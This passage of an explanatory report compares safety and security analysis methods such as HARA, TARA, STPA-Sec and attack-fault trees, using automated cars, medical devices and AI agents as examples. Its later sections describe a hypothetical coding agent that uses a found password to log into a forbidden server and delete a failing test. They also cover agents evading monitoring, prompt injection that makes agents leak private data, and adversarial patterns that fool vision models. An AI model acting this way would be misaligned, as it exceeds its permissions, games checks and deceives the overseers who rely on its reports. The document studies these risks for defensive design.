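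The method needs a list of components, so engineers use it during design and verification, later than SAHARA. They can reuse earlier rows when someone finds a new vulnerability, but the method depends on an accurate model of the system.

FMVEA also considers only single causes, which is a more serious limit for the car. This works for H1, because a miss by either sensor is enough to cause it. It works less well for H2, in which the car brakes hard for no reason, because H2 requires a camera detection and a radar echo at the same spot. The rows for a projected pedestrian and a false radar echo might both list "no effect", so an engineer who read them separately could overlook an attacker who causes both errors together.

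In *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework*, Armato, Khatun and Fischer (2026) apply a related method to automotive chips and add numerical factors for how closely the safety and security problems are related. They argue that traditional FMEA often overlooks vulnerabilities and consequences that the two fields share. In *Safety and Security Co-Engineering and Argumentation Framework*, Martin, Bramberger and colleagues consider methods such as SAHARA and FMVEA insufficient on their own and want manufacturers to embed them in a larger development process.

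### Two ratings from one system description

Pavlitska and colleagues keep HARA and TARA separate but begin both with the same item definition, which describes what the engineers are analysing. Their item is the perception module of an automated car, which takes camera images and passes a list of objects, or a map that labels every part of the image, to the path-planning program. The car has at least Level 3 driving automation, which means it drives itself in some conditions but a person must take over on request. A Level 4 car does not rely on a person to take over.

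After the common definition, the workflow splits into a safety analysis and a security analysis. For safety, analysts ask how the module could malfunction in different driving situations, identify hazards, assign ASILs and set safety goals. For security, they identify assets and the properties to protect, write threat scenarios, rate the risks and choose treatments. The results of the two analyses can then be compared for each weakness of the network.

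They apply the workflow to five limitations of neural networks, taken from a list by Sämann and colleagues:

- **Generalisation:** the network fails on objects or conditions unlike its training data.
- **Efficiency:** it needs so much computing power that its results may come too late.
- **Explainability:** engineers cannot readily see why it reached a result.
- **Plausibility:** it can be confident in something physically impossible, such as a floating pedestrian.
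- **Robustness:** small changes to the input can cause errors, including changes an attacker has chosen.

The table condenses the hazards and the nine threat scenarios that Pavlitska and colleagues rated.

| Limitation | Hazard | Threat scenario | Attack feasibility, with their reason | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Car misses an object in unfamiliar conditions | Unseen object causes an error | Medium: rare input | High |
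| | | Shift in the data causes a missed detection | Medium: rare input | High |
| Efficiency | Car brakes or steers too late | Fast-changing scenes slow the network | Medium: hard to exploit | Medium |
| | | Late output affects planning | Low: internal issue | Low |
| Explainability | Failures stay hidden during operation | Attacker causes an error that is hard to trace | Medium: traceability gap | Medium |
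| Plausibility | False obstacle causes a wrong manoeuvre | Attacker adds an object that makes no sense in the scene | Low: detectable if monitored | Medium |
| Robustness | Crafted input causes a crash or a missed detection | Crafted object disturbs the sensor data | Medium: physical access | High |
| | | Manipulated images poison the training data | High: easy injection | High |
| | | Sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | Medium: physical proximity | High |

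Robustness matters greatly for both safety and security. In HARA, they rate its controllability as C3, because a car at Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. In TARA, all three of its threat scenarios have a high risk. They see a particularly strong link between safety and security here, since the same sensitivity to small changes can cause a crash by accident and let an attacker cause one.

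They rate controllability for plausibility as C2, because a driver can possibly regain control after the car reacts to a false obstacle. With equal severity and exposure, this would make the ASIL one letter lower than for robustness. They conclude that implausible outputs have a relatively low safety impact but a higher security risk. An attacker could add something that makes no physical sense but still looks believable to the network, misleading the car without triggering its usual safety responses.

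The explanation is reasonable, but the ratings support it only weakly. The security risk for plausibility is medium, which is lower than every rating for robustness and no higher than the one for explainability. Pavlitska and colleagues call it "higher" than the safety impact, but this compares a risk value with a HARA rating, and the two scales have no common unit.

The controllability ratings are also based on different cars. Plausibility is rated C2 for a car with a driver who might take over, while robustness is rated C3 for a car without such a driver. If both ratings were for a Level 4 car, nobody could correct its reaction to a false obstacle, and plausibility would also get C3. Part of the difference in safety importance therefore comes from the choice of car, even though both ratings start from the same item definition.

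The developers of SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system, ranked similar hazards in the opposite order, rating ghost braking as harder to control than a missed pedestrian. Both teams may be right because the two systems differ, but an engineer cannot copy a controllability rating from one car to another without checking who is driving each one.

### Accidents and attacks in the wrong rating

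Several of the ratings by Pavlitska and colleagues mix accidental and deliberate causes. The clearest case is generalisation, which they rate as medium feasibility because of "rare input". Feasibility should describe how much effort an attacker needs, not how often something happens by itself.

Engineers who used a hazard's natural frequency as its attack feasibility would underrate some attacks and overrate others. A sofa in a traffic lane is rare, but anyone with a van can put one there, so its attack feasibility is high. Fog is common in many places, but an attacker can't easily produce it on a whole street, so its attack feasibility is low.

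Correcting the entry would not change the rating of the unseen object, because with high feasibility its risk would still be high, as it is for poisoned training data. The other generalisation scenario, a shift in the data, would change more. If the shift comes from a new season or a new style of clothing, there is no attacker, and the entry belongs in the hazard analysis. Pavlitska and colleagues describe an attacker when they first list the threats, for example someone who deliberately puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car, but they leave the attacker out of the later rating.

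Conversely, the HARA describes the robustness hazard as an error "from crafted adversarial inputs", which are an attack. The same attack therefore counts towards both the safety and the security rating, which makes agreement between them less informative. That row also omits accidental causes such as noise and blur.

Pavlitska and colleagues rate the poisoning of training data as easy, but they leave the training and update process out of their list of relevant assets, on the grounds that the five limitations do not affect it directly. The difficulty of poisoning depends on that process. For example, an outsider can more easily add images to a collection from the internet than to one that the manufacturer films and labels itself.

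The reasons for the other robustness ratings are also incomplete. "Physical proximity" explains why the sticker attack is not trivial, but it doesn't cover the chance that the sticker works. In the car-park tests on production cars, nearly all the stickers failed even though the researchers had full access to the signs. For a learned component, an engineer needs to rate both the chance of finding a pattern that works on the target car and the chance of putting it in place.

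A three-step scale also hides differences between attacks. All three robustness scenarios are rated high risk, although one has high feasibility and the other two have medium. A manufacturer that could afford only one countermeasure could not decide which scenario to address from the risk values alone.

### Would other raters agree?

Pavlitska and colleagues state that they assigned the ratings by their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts to check them, and that they covered only camera-based perception, which leaves out radar. They describe the analysis as deliberately qualitative, meant to find the areas that most need closer study. The ratings can serve that purpose, but they are less suitable for setting the requirements of a particular car.

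The two earlier studies closest to Pavlitska and colleagues' joint study address only security. According to the joint study, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) applied TARA to the perception system of automated vehicles, with attacks on traffic signs as one scenario. Grosse and Alahi (2024) rated the exposure and severity of published attacks on several driving tasks but did not carry out a complete TARA. The joint study adds the hazard analysis and limitations that security researchers have considered less often, such as plausibility. Each study divides the subject differently, so their ratings cannot be used to check one another.

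A proper test would have several teams rate the same car independently, which neither the joint study nor the accelerator example did. Lisova and colleagues note that differences in experience between teams would most likely affect the results of at least one related method, CHASSIS, in which teams describe how people could misuse a system.

Small disagreements between engineers can greatly change an ASIL. Suppose three engineers agree that the collision in H1 could be fatal (S3). The first rates exposure E3 and controllability C2, which gives ASIL B. The second rates both factors one class higher than the first, which gives ASIL D, the strictest level. The third rates both one class lower than the first, which gives H1 no ASIL.

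Even the definitions of the factors vary. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) defines exposure as the frequency or likelihood of the hazard, while the 2018 paper on control design defines it as the frequency of the driving situation. For H1, the first definition would include how rarely the network misses a pedestrian and could give a much lower class. The 2024 paper also counts the system's ability to prevent harm as part of controllability, while the 2018 paper counts only the driver's. Two teams that agree on all the facts about the car could therefore assign different ASILs.

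## How can faults and attacks be analysed as failures of control?

Engineers can treat an accident or an attack as a failure of control, in which part of the system gives an unsafe command or omits a necessary one. For the car with automatic emergency braking, they start with the command to brake and work out when its absence would endanger a pedestrian. They then look for faults or attackers that could prevent the command. This order helps them write requirements that cover both kinds of cause, but it doesn't show how likely either is. They can also use this approach to analyse AI agents that exceed their authority without an outside attacker, behaviour that is neither a fault nor an attack in the usual sense.

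### From losses to unsafe commands

The main method of this kind is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps.

The engineers begin by identifying losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, such as a death, damage to the car or a leak of private data. The car's hazards are still H1 (no braking for a pedestrian) and H2 (hard braking without cause). "The detector fails" would be a poor choice of hazard because it is only one cause, and the team could overlook others. The engineers then invert each hazard to get a constraint, so H1 becomes "the car must brake when a pedestrian is in its path".

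Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. In the car, the driver supervises a control program, which commands the brakes. The program has a process model, its current picture of the situation, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "road clear", and a control algorithm, the rule that turns this picture into a command. The network's detections and the radar's readings are feedback that updates the picture. If the network misses a pedestrian, the picture is wrong, and the program can give the wrong command even though it follows its rule correctly.

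The engineers then look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The context matters because no useful command is always unsafe. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's automatic brake is necessary on landing and dangerous during a normal take-off. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

| How the command is unsafe | Example in the car | Hazard |
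|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The program does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path | H1 |
| The controller gives it | The program commands hard braking when the road is clear | H2 |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The program commands braking at 50 km/h when the pedestrian is 5 metres away | H1 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The program releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still ahead | H1 |

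Leveson and Thomas tell engineers to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case. The first row therefore belongs in the table even though the driver can brake. In HARA, by contrast, a hazard gets a lower rating if the driver can easily avoid the harm.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. A scenario may explain why the controller gives the wrong command, or how a correct command could fail to take effect, for instance because a brake line leaks. This step depends heavily on the analysts' imagination. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal structure, partly because newcomers can get stuck here and reviewers need a way to find gaps.

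### One unsafe command with two causes

The first row of the table shows how an accident and an attack can lead to the same requirement. In the accidental scenario, a woman steps off the kerb with the low sun behind her. Glare hides her outline, and the network reports no pedestrian for two seconds. The radar receives an echo from her position, but the control program brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle. Its process model shows a clear road, so it gives no brake command.

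In an attack scenario, a man who has studied a similar detector prints a pattern on his T-shirt to fool the network, then steps off the same kerb at noon. The network again reports no pedestrian for two seconds, the radar receives an echo, and the program gives no command.

Both scenarios lead to the constraint that the control program must not treat the road as clear while the radar is tracking an object in the car's path that the camera has not identified. The manufacturer could meet this constraint by making the car drive more slowly until the camera identifies the object or the car has passed it. At 30 km/h, the car needs about 5 metres to stop, compared with 14 metres at 50 km/h.

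The constraint covers both causes because it applies to the control program. If the engineers had instead written a constraint for the network, such as "detect pedestrians in low sun", they could have met it by adding training images taken at dusk, and the T-shirt attack would still have worked. An analysis can therefore include both kinds of cause but produce a fix for only one.

The shared constraint would also make the car slow down for some harmless objects, because a radar can return echoes from them. The engineers have to check the new behaviour against H2 before they accept it.

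A control structure diagram can also hide some common causes. Leveson and Thomas explain that the diagram does not usually show physical relationships, such as how close two components are. A pedestrian painted on a wall can mislead both the camera and the radar, but the diagram shows these sensors as separate arrows into the control program, so an engineer could mistake them for independent checks.

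### What STPA-Sec adds

STPA-Sec extends STPA to deliberate causes. According to the handbook, the work on the control structure and the unsafe control actions is the same for safety, security and privacy. The main difference is in the loss scenarios, where analysts also consider what an attacker could do. In the braking example, the T-shirt is the only part that STPA-Sec adds.

Engineers can also use the method for losses unrelated to H1 or H2. If the manufacturer lists the theft of street footage as a loss, the team can look for unsafe commands that would release it, such as sending images from a database to a user who lacks permission to see them.

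In *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019) applied STPA and STPA-Sec to emergency braking in a car that does not rely on a human driver. They used the analysis to find gaps in existing designs and to set requirements for new ones.

Starting the analysis from the command also helps engineers find combined causes, which FMVEA can miss. An engineer who asks how the program could command hard braking on a clear road will soon think of an attacker who fakes both a detection and a radar echo.

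The method does not rank scenarios by priority. It would lead to the same unsafe action and constraint for a T-shirt that takes a year to design as for one that anyone can buy. The team still needs a method such as TARA to rate attack feasibility, and road data to estimate how often glare occurs.

### Bringing data and training into the control structure

In a standard STPA of the car, the network appears as a source of feedback. The analysts can record that it might miss a pedestrian, but the diagram doesn't include the people who chose its training images. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components and found that most covered only the system in operation. Its summary table lists five that dealt with security and two that modelled the development process.

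They propose an extended method, DeepSTPA, in which the control structure also covers data preparation, training and evaluation. The developers become controllers, and their decisions become control actions. For the car's network, the added actions would include:

- instructions to annotators about what to label
- the choice of training images and settings
- approval of new weights for the cars

Engineers can look for unsafe versions of these actions in the same way as for the brakes. One example is approving new weights when pedestrians in wheelchairs are unlabelled, whether by mistake or through sabotage. In either case, the constraint is that nobody approves new weights until an independent team has checked the labels for each group of pedestrians.

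The check needs to cover each group separately because a random sample can miss a small one. If wheelchair users make up 0.2 percent of the pedestrians in the training set, a random sample of 500 pedestrians would include none of them about 37 percent of the time. The deliberate scenario also requires limits on access, because someone who can alter both the labels and the check could hide the change.

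Analysing the larger control structure can also reveal missing feedback. Suppose the manufacturer collects images from the road whenever the network detects a pedestrian and the car brakes. It would learn about needless braking but seldom about missed pedestrians, because failing to detect someone doesn't trigger image collection. The developers would need another signal, such as the driver braking sharply when the network has detected no pedestrian.

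DeepSTPA also extends the control structure into the network, layer by layer. The published case study covers an emergency-braking system, unlike the camera-based detector in the car. The system learned when to brake through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error and is rewarded for good results. Qi, Dong and colleagues identify an incomplete reward as one unsafe action. For example, a reward that penalised collisions but not needless braking could train the system to cause H2.

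Another unsafe action in the analysis is using too large a filter in one layer, so that the layer extracts too little information. This is a less useful basis for a constraint, because engineers would not know at what filter size the car starts to miss pedestrians and would have to test the whole network anyway.

The evidence that DeepSTPA finds more than STPA is weak. Qi, Dong and colleagues compare the two in a table of their own judgements, where STPA identifies hazards and their causes "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively". They took the STPA results from an earlier paper on emergency braking. A larger diagram contains more control actions, so analysts will find more ways for them to go wrong. Nobody checked how many of the additional causes could lead to an accident. They also rate DeepSTPA as high in cost and difficulty and STPA as low in both.

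How much STPA needs adapting depends on the type of learned component. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied it to three systems: a linear model that warns clinicians of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The basic steps carried over but needed adjusting for systems that are opaque, act with more autonomy or produce complex outputs.

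When the control algorithm is a linear model, an analyst can read its coefficients and see which measurements raise the warning, but she can't read an image network this way. In the insulin system, no clinician approves each dose, so there are fewer chances to correct a wrong output. The analysis also required a lot of contact with the developers. For the insulin case, the lead author met two reinforcement-learning researchers monthly for eight months.

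### Automating the search for attacks on medical devices

Finding attack scenarios takes security knowledge that many developers of medical software lack. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates this part of STPA-Sec for medical devices with learned components. The tool looks for ways to feed false data to a model in use. In an insulin system, for example, an attacker might intercept the Bluetooth link from a glucose meter and change the reading, which could lead the model to recommend the wrong dose.

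A security analyst gives SAMD the device's control structure and documents. The tool first extracts the names of technologies, such as Bluetooth or an operating system, and searches a public database for known vulnerabilities in each. A language model then discards the vulnerabilities that an attacker could not plausibly use to insert false data. Finally, a language model writes a five-stage attack scenario for each remaining vulnerability, from gathering information to the effect on the patient.

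Hallajiyan and colleagues tried it on five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The devices recommend insulin doses, measure bone density, detect eye disease, assess embryos, and measure pulse and breathing from video.

| Stage | Reported result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technologies | 100% precision | The tool found all 30 technologies named in the documents |
| Retrieving vulnerabilities | 63.2% precision | The researchers confirmed 36 of the 57 vulnerabilities it selected |
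| Writing attack scenarios | 95.3% accuracy | Two language models judged 36 scenarios |

The 100 percent applies only to technologies that the public documents mention. Manufacturers keep many others confidential, so an analyst without access to internal documents could score 100 percent and still miss a vulnerable part.

Precision is the share of a tool's selections that are correct, so it does not measure how many relevant vulnerabilities the tool missed. SAMD rejected 108 vulnerabilities, and the researchers checked a random 22 of them by hand. None was relevant, which is encouraging, but SAMD could still have missed some. If 12 of the 108 had been relevant, a random sample of 22 would still have contained none of them about 5 percent of the time. The tool would then have found only 36 of 48 relevant vulnerabilities, or 75 percent.

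The check also could not reveal vulnerabilities that SAMD never retrieved. SAMD takes only the ten most recent records for each technology, and 35 of the 36 confirmed vulnerabilities dated from 2025. It could therefore miss an older vulnerability in a hospital computer that nobody has updated.

The 95.3 percent figure warrants even more caution because it is an unweighted average of five device scores. Four devices scored 100 percent, including the embryo device, which had only one scenario. The eye-disease device scored 76.5 percent and accounted for 17 of the 36 scenarios. Counting every scenario equally gives 32 correct out of 36, or about 89 percent.

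Nobody carried out the attacks. Two judges, also language models, checked whether each step was consistent with the device's description and the known vulnerability, and a scenario counted as correct only if both accepted every step. This is stricter than using one judge, but two models can make the same mistake about how a device works.

The researchers examined five scenarios by hand when choosing a language model, and judged 96.2 percent of the best model's steps to be correct. At that rate, if errors were independent, a five-step scenario would be entirely correct only about 82 percent of the time.

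SAMD is most useful as a quick source of candidate attacks. For the eye-disease device, Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that the same analysis would take a person about 5.5 hours, compared with about three minutes for the tool. They still recommend that a person review the results. A safety engineer would also have to add accidental causes, such as a worn glucose sensor, because the tool searches only for attacks.

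### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through tools, such as email or a database. In STPA terms, the agent is a controller, its tool calls are control actions, and the results of those calls are feedback.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, and the agent offers to move the meeting. When it notifies the user's colleague, it mentions the medical appointment. The unsafe control action is sending the colleague an email that contains the user's private information.

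This example has no attacker, but the same email could result from a mistaken instruction or an injected one. The user might carelessly tell the agent to explain every change in full, or an outsider might use the description of a meeting invitation to tell the agent to list the user's other appointments in its next email. The second case is a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in data that the agent reads.

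Prompt injection works because an agent receives feedback and instructions in the same form. In the car, a misleading image can cause the control program to treat the road as clear, but it can't give the program a new rule for braking. An agent chooses its next action based on text that includes its tool results, so a calendar entry can change both its representation of the situation and its goal.

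A sequence of calls can also be dangerous even if each call is harmless on its own. Doshi and colleagues mention a case on GitHub in which injected instructions caused an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. The agent may need permission to do both in its ordinary work, so an engineer who checked each tool separately might miss the problem.

One defence is to have another model look for suspicious inputs or tool calls. If it stopped 99 percent of injection attempts, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would still have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Doshi and colleagues therefore want to enforce limits with fixed rules outside the agent.

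They derive the rules from an adapted STPA. The analysts list the people whom the agent affects, what each of them values and how the agent could violate those values. The user values privacy, and the other people at the meeting value prompt notice of changes. From these values, the researchers derive two rules:

- An email must not contain data that is private to someone other than its recipient, unless the user approves.
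- After changing an event, the agent must immediately send one email to each person attending it.

The first rule limits data flow, and the second limits the order of tool calls. A separate program would intercept each call and apply the rules before it took effect. The program could block a call, require one, allow one without asking, or ask the user to confirm. It should ask only in doubtful cases, because people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading.

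The rule about private data covers both the careless user and the malicious invitation, just as the car's constraint covered both glare and the T-shirt. A program can enforce the rule without checking why the agent chose to send the email.

Enforcing the rule requires knowing which data are private, however. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool attach labels for confidentiality, trustworthiness and what the tool can do. The rule could fail if a developer mislabels a tool by accident or an attacker supplies one with false labels. The researchers suggest that companies limit agents to tools from trusted vendors or require certified labels.

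So far, Doshi and colleagues have tested the idea only in a formal model, using software that searches all possible sequences of steps up to a certain length. The search quickly found leaks of private data without the rules but found none once they were added. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the attendees under the rules. Doshi and colleagues left the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent for future work, so the result does not show how often labels would be wrong or how much useful work the rules would block.

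### How many attacks can defenders anticipate?

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested STPA-Sec in an exercise with two teams. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes the exercise, which concerned a swarm of drones that guards a military base. One person supervises the swarm through an AI agent, and a vision model detects intruders. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose countermeasures. The attackers, who did not have full knowledge of the design, used a modified version to plan attacks.

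Both teams identified the same four losses, but the defenders put loss of life first and the attackers put the loss of sensitive information first. The hazards they identified also largely matched, but only the attackers included a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

The attackers proposed 21 attacks, 11 of which the defenders had not anticipated. Three attacks succeeded and seven succeeded partially. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. It did so for the other ten, but the exercise also shows how incomplete one team's list of scenarios can be. No team used a different method, so the exercise provides no evidence that STPA-Sec works better than the alternatives.

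Three of the attacks aimed to produce the same unsafe action, a drone that gives no alert when an intruder is present:

- Intruders disguised themselves as friendly forces. This failed because the defenders had given friendly forces visual markers.
- Intruders wore printed patterns to hide from the vision model. The teams could not settle the outcome without a practical test.
- Intruders created ambiguous signals elsewhere, and the drone left its route to investigate. This succeeded, and the defenders had no countermeasure.

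In the decoy attack, the drone investigated an unclear signal, as its designers intended, and so left part of the base unguarded. The attack did not require the vision model to make a mistake. A stray animal could draw the drone away in the same way. A security team that tested only the vision model would probably have overlooked both causes, which supports analysing the whole control structure.

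Walsh and colleagues state that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in whether someone intended harm. A rule that kept one drone on the planned route would help against both the animal and the intruder, so this claim fits the decoy well. It fits the printed pattern less well, because training a model to resist such patterns may not help it in fog.

### Agents that exceed their authority without an attacker

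Suppose a software engineer asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass and tells it not to change the test server. The agent finds a password in a file, logs in to the server and removes the test. The agent has taken an action it had no authority to take, although no outsider has attacked the company and no part of the system has broken in the ordinary sense.

A safety engineer could call this an accident and estimate how often it happens. But the estimate might soon be out of date, because an agent that can no longer find the password may try another route to the same result. A security engineer could call the agent an attacker, but attack feasibility would be hard to rate because the agent already has access to the code and its goal came from the company's own engineer.

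STPA can describe this case even though it fits neither of the two categories. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from obedience because a controller can have authority over something that does not follow its commands. The engineer's instruction to leave the server alone is a control action, and the agent's failure to follow it is a scenario in which a safe command does not take effect. One possible constraint is that the server must reject any change an engineer has not approved, whatever password the agent uses.

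In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they modelled from public documents. In their control structure, a safety and security team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. The agent is therefore both a controller and something that others control.

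One unsafe control action is the safety team shutting down the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. This can happen without any component failing, because the team may receive the warning late or have to wait for approval before acting. If monitoring took 30 minutes to raise an alarm and the agent acted every ten seconds, the agent would have taken 180 actions before the alarm. A correct shutdown command would then be of little use unless the team could also reverse the agent's changes.

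Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents named someone with the authority to expand a model's deployment, but nobody with the authority to reduce it. Companies may have assigned that authority internally, so this is evidence about what outsiders can verify, not about how any company works. The researchers add that other analysts might draw a different control structure from the same documents.

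Another of their methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how normal variation in everyday work can combine to cause harm. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Over several months, tests the agent wrote may also become part of the standard for judging its later work. Both can weaken oversight without the agent intending it.

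FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent that strategically evaded monitoring would violate this assumption. The method is therefore least suitable for analysing unauthorised agents that behave like attackers. Engineers can still use STPA, but they have to write scenarios in which the agent looks for ways around each constraint, as a security team would for a human intruder.

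A shared threat model therefore needs to include the component itself as a third type of origin, besides accidents and outside attackers. The agent has all the access its permissions allow, and passwords it finds may extend that access. Its knowledge includes every file it can read. It may repeat an action within seconds and adapt when something blocks it. It could also defeat any review that relies on its own explanation. A suitable test is to give the agent a task it can't complete within its permissions and see whether it stops, asks for approval or finds another way.

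## Can failures and attacks share one probability model?

Engineers can put failures and attacks in one diagram and calculate a joint probability for a hazard, but the calculation needs an attack rate, and they rarely have a sound estimate of one. They can instead work out how frequent attacks would have to be to cause the hazard as often as failures do. For the car with automatic emergency braking, that frequency depends heavily on how the control program combines readings from its two sensors and on whether the sensors tend to fail together.

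### Fault trees and attack trees

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a hazard, the top event, and works down to its causes. Engineers have used fault trees to study reliability since the 1960s, according to *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022). The causes they do not break down further are called basic events. Gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do.

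The gates depend on the design. In the current car, a miss by either sensor causes H1 (no braking for a pedestrian), so H1 has an OR gate. If the manufacturer let either sensor trigger the brakes, H1 would occur only if both missed, so it would have an AND gate.

Engineers use the tree to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. The current car has two for H1, a camera miss and a radar miss, either of which is enough by itself. The redesigned car has one, which contains both misses.

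Attack trees have the same structure as fault trees and were inspired by fault tree analysis, according to *Uniform analysis of fault trees through model transformations* (Ruijters, Schivo and colleagues, 2017). The top event is the attacker's goal, and the basic events are steps towards it. To hide from both sensors, for example, an attacker might need a printed pattern for the camera and a coat lining that absorbs radar.

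An OR gate can require a different calculation in an attack tree than in a fault tree. Suppose an attacker has two disguises, one that works 30 percent of the time and one that works 20 percent of the time. The usual fault-tree formula gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 percent, because it assumes that both events get a chance to happen. An attacker who can wear only one disguise will choose the better one and succeed 30 percent of the time.

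Kumar and Stoelinga (2017), in *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees*, combine failures and attack steps in a single model called an attack-fault tree. Analysts can use it to find the most likely attack path, the expected impact of an attack, or the attack step that most affects a result. They can also restrict the search to what is possible within a given time or budget. The paper demonstrates the method on three case studies.

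### A worked example for H1

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the manufacturer has redesigned the car so that either sensor can trigger the brakes. The attack-fault tree for one encounter with a pedestrian is:

- **H1: the car does not brake** (OR)
  - **Both sensors miss by accident** (AND)
    - the camera's network misses the pedestrian: 1 in 1,000
    - the radar misses the pedestrian: 1 in 1,000
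  - **An attack hides the pedestrian** (AND)
    - an attack is present: 1 in 100,000
    - the attack defeats both sensors: 3 in 10

Let c and d be the miss rates of the camera and the radar, r the share of encounters with an attack, and q the chance that an attack defeats both sensors. If accidental misses are independent, then

probability of H1 ≈ c × d + r × q

The first product is one in a million and the second is three in a million, so H1 happens in about four encounters in a million. Attacks occur in only one encounter in 100,000 but account for three quarters of H1 cases. The redundancy that protects the car against accidental failures does not help against the attack, because the attack is a common cause, one event that defeats both sensors.

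The engineers can now leave r unknown and ask when attacks would cause H1 as often as accidents do. Setting the two products equal gives

r = c × d / q = 0.000001 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3 in a million

For a fleet with 100,000 encounters a day, this break-even rate is one attack every three days. Above that rate, attacks cause most cases of H1.

The result depends on accidental misses being independent. Suppose instead that both sensors perform worse in heavy snow, which occurs in 1 percent of encounters. In snow each sensor misses 9 percent of pedestrians, and otherwise each misses one in 10,000. Each sensor's average miss rate is still about one in 1,000. But in snow both miss the same pedestrian 0.81 percent of the time, which adds 81 joint misses per million encounters overall.

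| Per million encounters | Both sensors must detect | Either can trigger, independent misses | Either can trigger, misses cluster in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 by accident | 1,999 | 1 | 81 |
| H1 by attack | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Break-even attack rate | 1 in 150 encounters | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 3,700 |

The same attack therefore accounts for a negligible share of the danger in one design and most of it in another. Adding redundancy makes the car safer overall but raises the share of the remaining danger that comes from attacks. An engineer who wrongly assumes that component failures are independent will underestimate the risk of accidents and so overestimate that share.

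Assuming that two sensors fail independently makes testing much shorter. To show with 95 percent confidence that one sensor misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 representative encounters without a miss. If both sensors meet that rate and fail independently, multiplying the rates gives at most one joint miss in a million. Showing this directly would take about three million encounters without a joint miss. However, the shorter test is unlikely to reveal how often the sensors fail together in snow. The team also needs new evidence about the network's miss rate after retraining it.

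The value of q matters as much as r. If an attack defeats both sensors only 3 percent of the time, the break-even rate rises tenfold, to 33 in a million. q has to be the attack's success rate against the whole car, which can be far lower than the rate measured on a detector alone.

### Why attack rates are hard to estimate

The attack rate r depends on what people decide to do, and an attacker can choose the moment when the car is weakest. Suppose a printed T-shirt hides its wearer from the camera 30 percent of the time but has no effect on the radar. In the redesigned car, a randomly timed attempt succeeds only if the radar also misses, a chance of 3 in 10,000. If the attacker waits for a car with slush visibly blocking its radar, the chance is 3 in 10. Multiplying average rates would underestimate this attack's chance of success by a factor of 1,000.

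Attackers also reuse methods that work. *Open Problems when Mapping Automotive Security Levels to System Requirements* points out that someone who has exploited a vulnerability in one vehicle can use the same method on every vehicle of that model, and sometimes on all of a manufacturer's vehicles. Attacks may therefore come in bursts. One attack in 100,000 encounters is one a day for the example fleet, or 3,650 in ten years. If all 3,650 came in the month after someone posted a working design online, there would be about 120 a day. At a success rate of 30 percent, these would cause H1 about 36 times a day, compared with once every ten days by accident.

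The rate r can also change when the manufacturer changes the design. If an improved detector reduces q from 30 to 3 percent, the formula predicts a tenfold drop in successful attacks, provided r stays the same. But attackers adapt, so r may change, and attack records from the old design would then be poor evidence about the new one.

Analysts can get attack probabilities automatically from data on software vulnerabilities. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents tools that generate attack-fault trees for systems that adapt while running, such as drones. The tools take these probabilities from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a published vulnerability within a year of its disclosure.

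Such a score is useful for deciding which vulnerability to fix first, but the calculation needs a rate. A score of 10 percent means that someone, somewhere, may use the vulnerability, but it does not give the chance that they will attack this drone, or how many times. Pekaric and colleagues also assume an exponential distribution, in which the attack rate stays constant over time. A burst of copied attacks would violate that assumption. A pattern printed on a coat would normally have no entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, so it would have no score.

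Pekaric and colleagues left out attacker profiles because experts would have to write them by hand, and inaccurate profiles could create a false sense of security. Engineers can still add profiles to the trees manually. The researchers evaluated the tools in a workshop with experts and measured their running time, but neither test can establish whether the attack probabilities are right.

### Working without an attack rate

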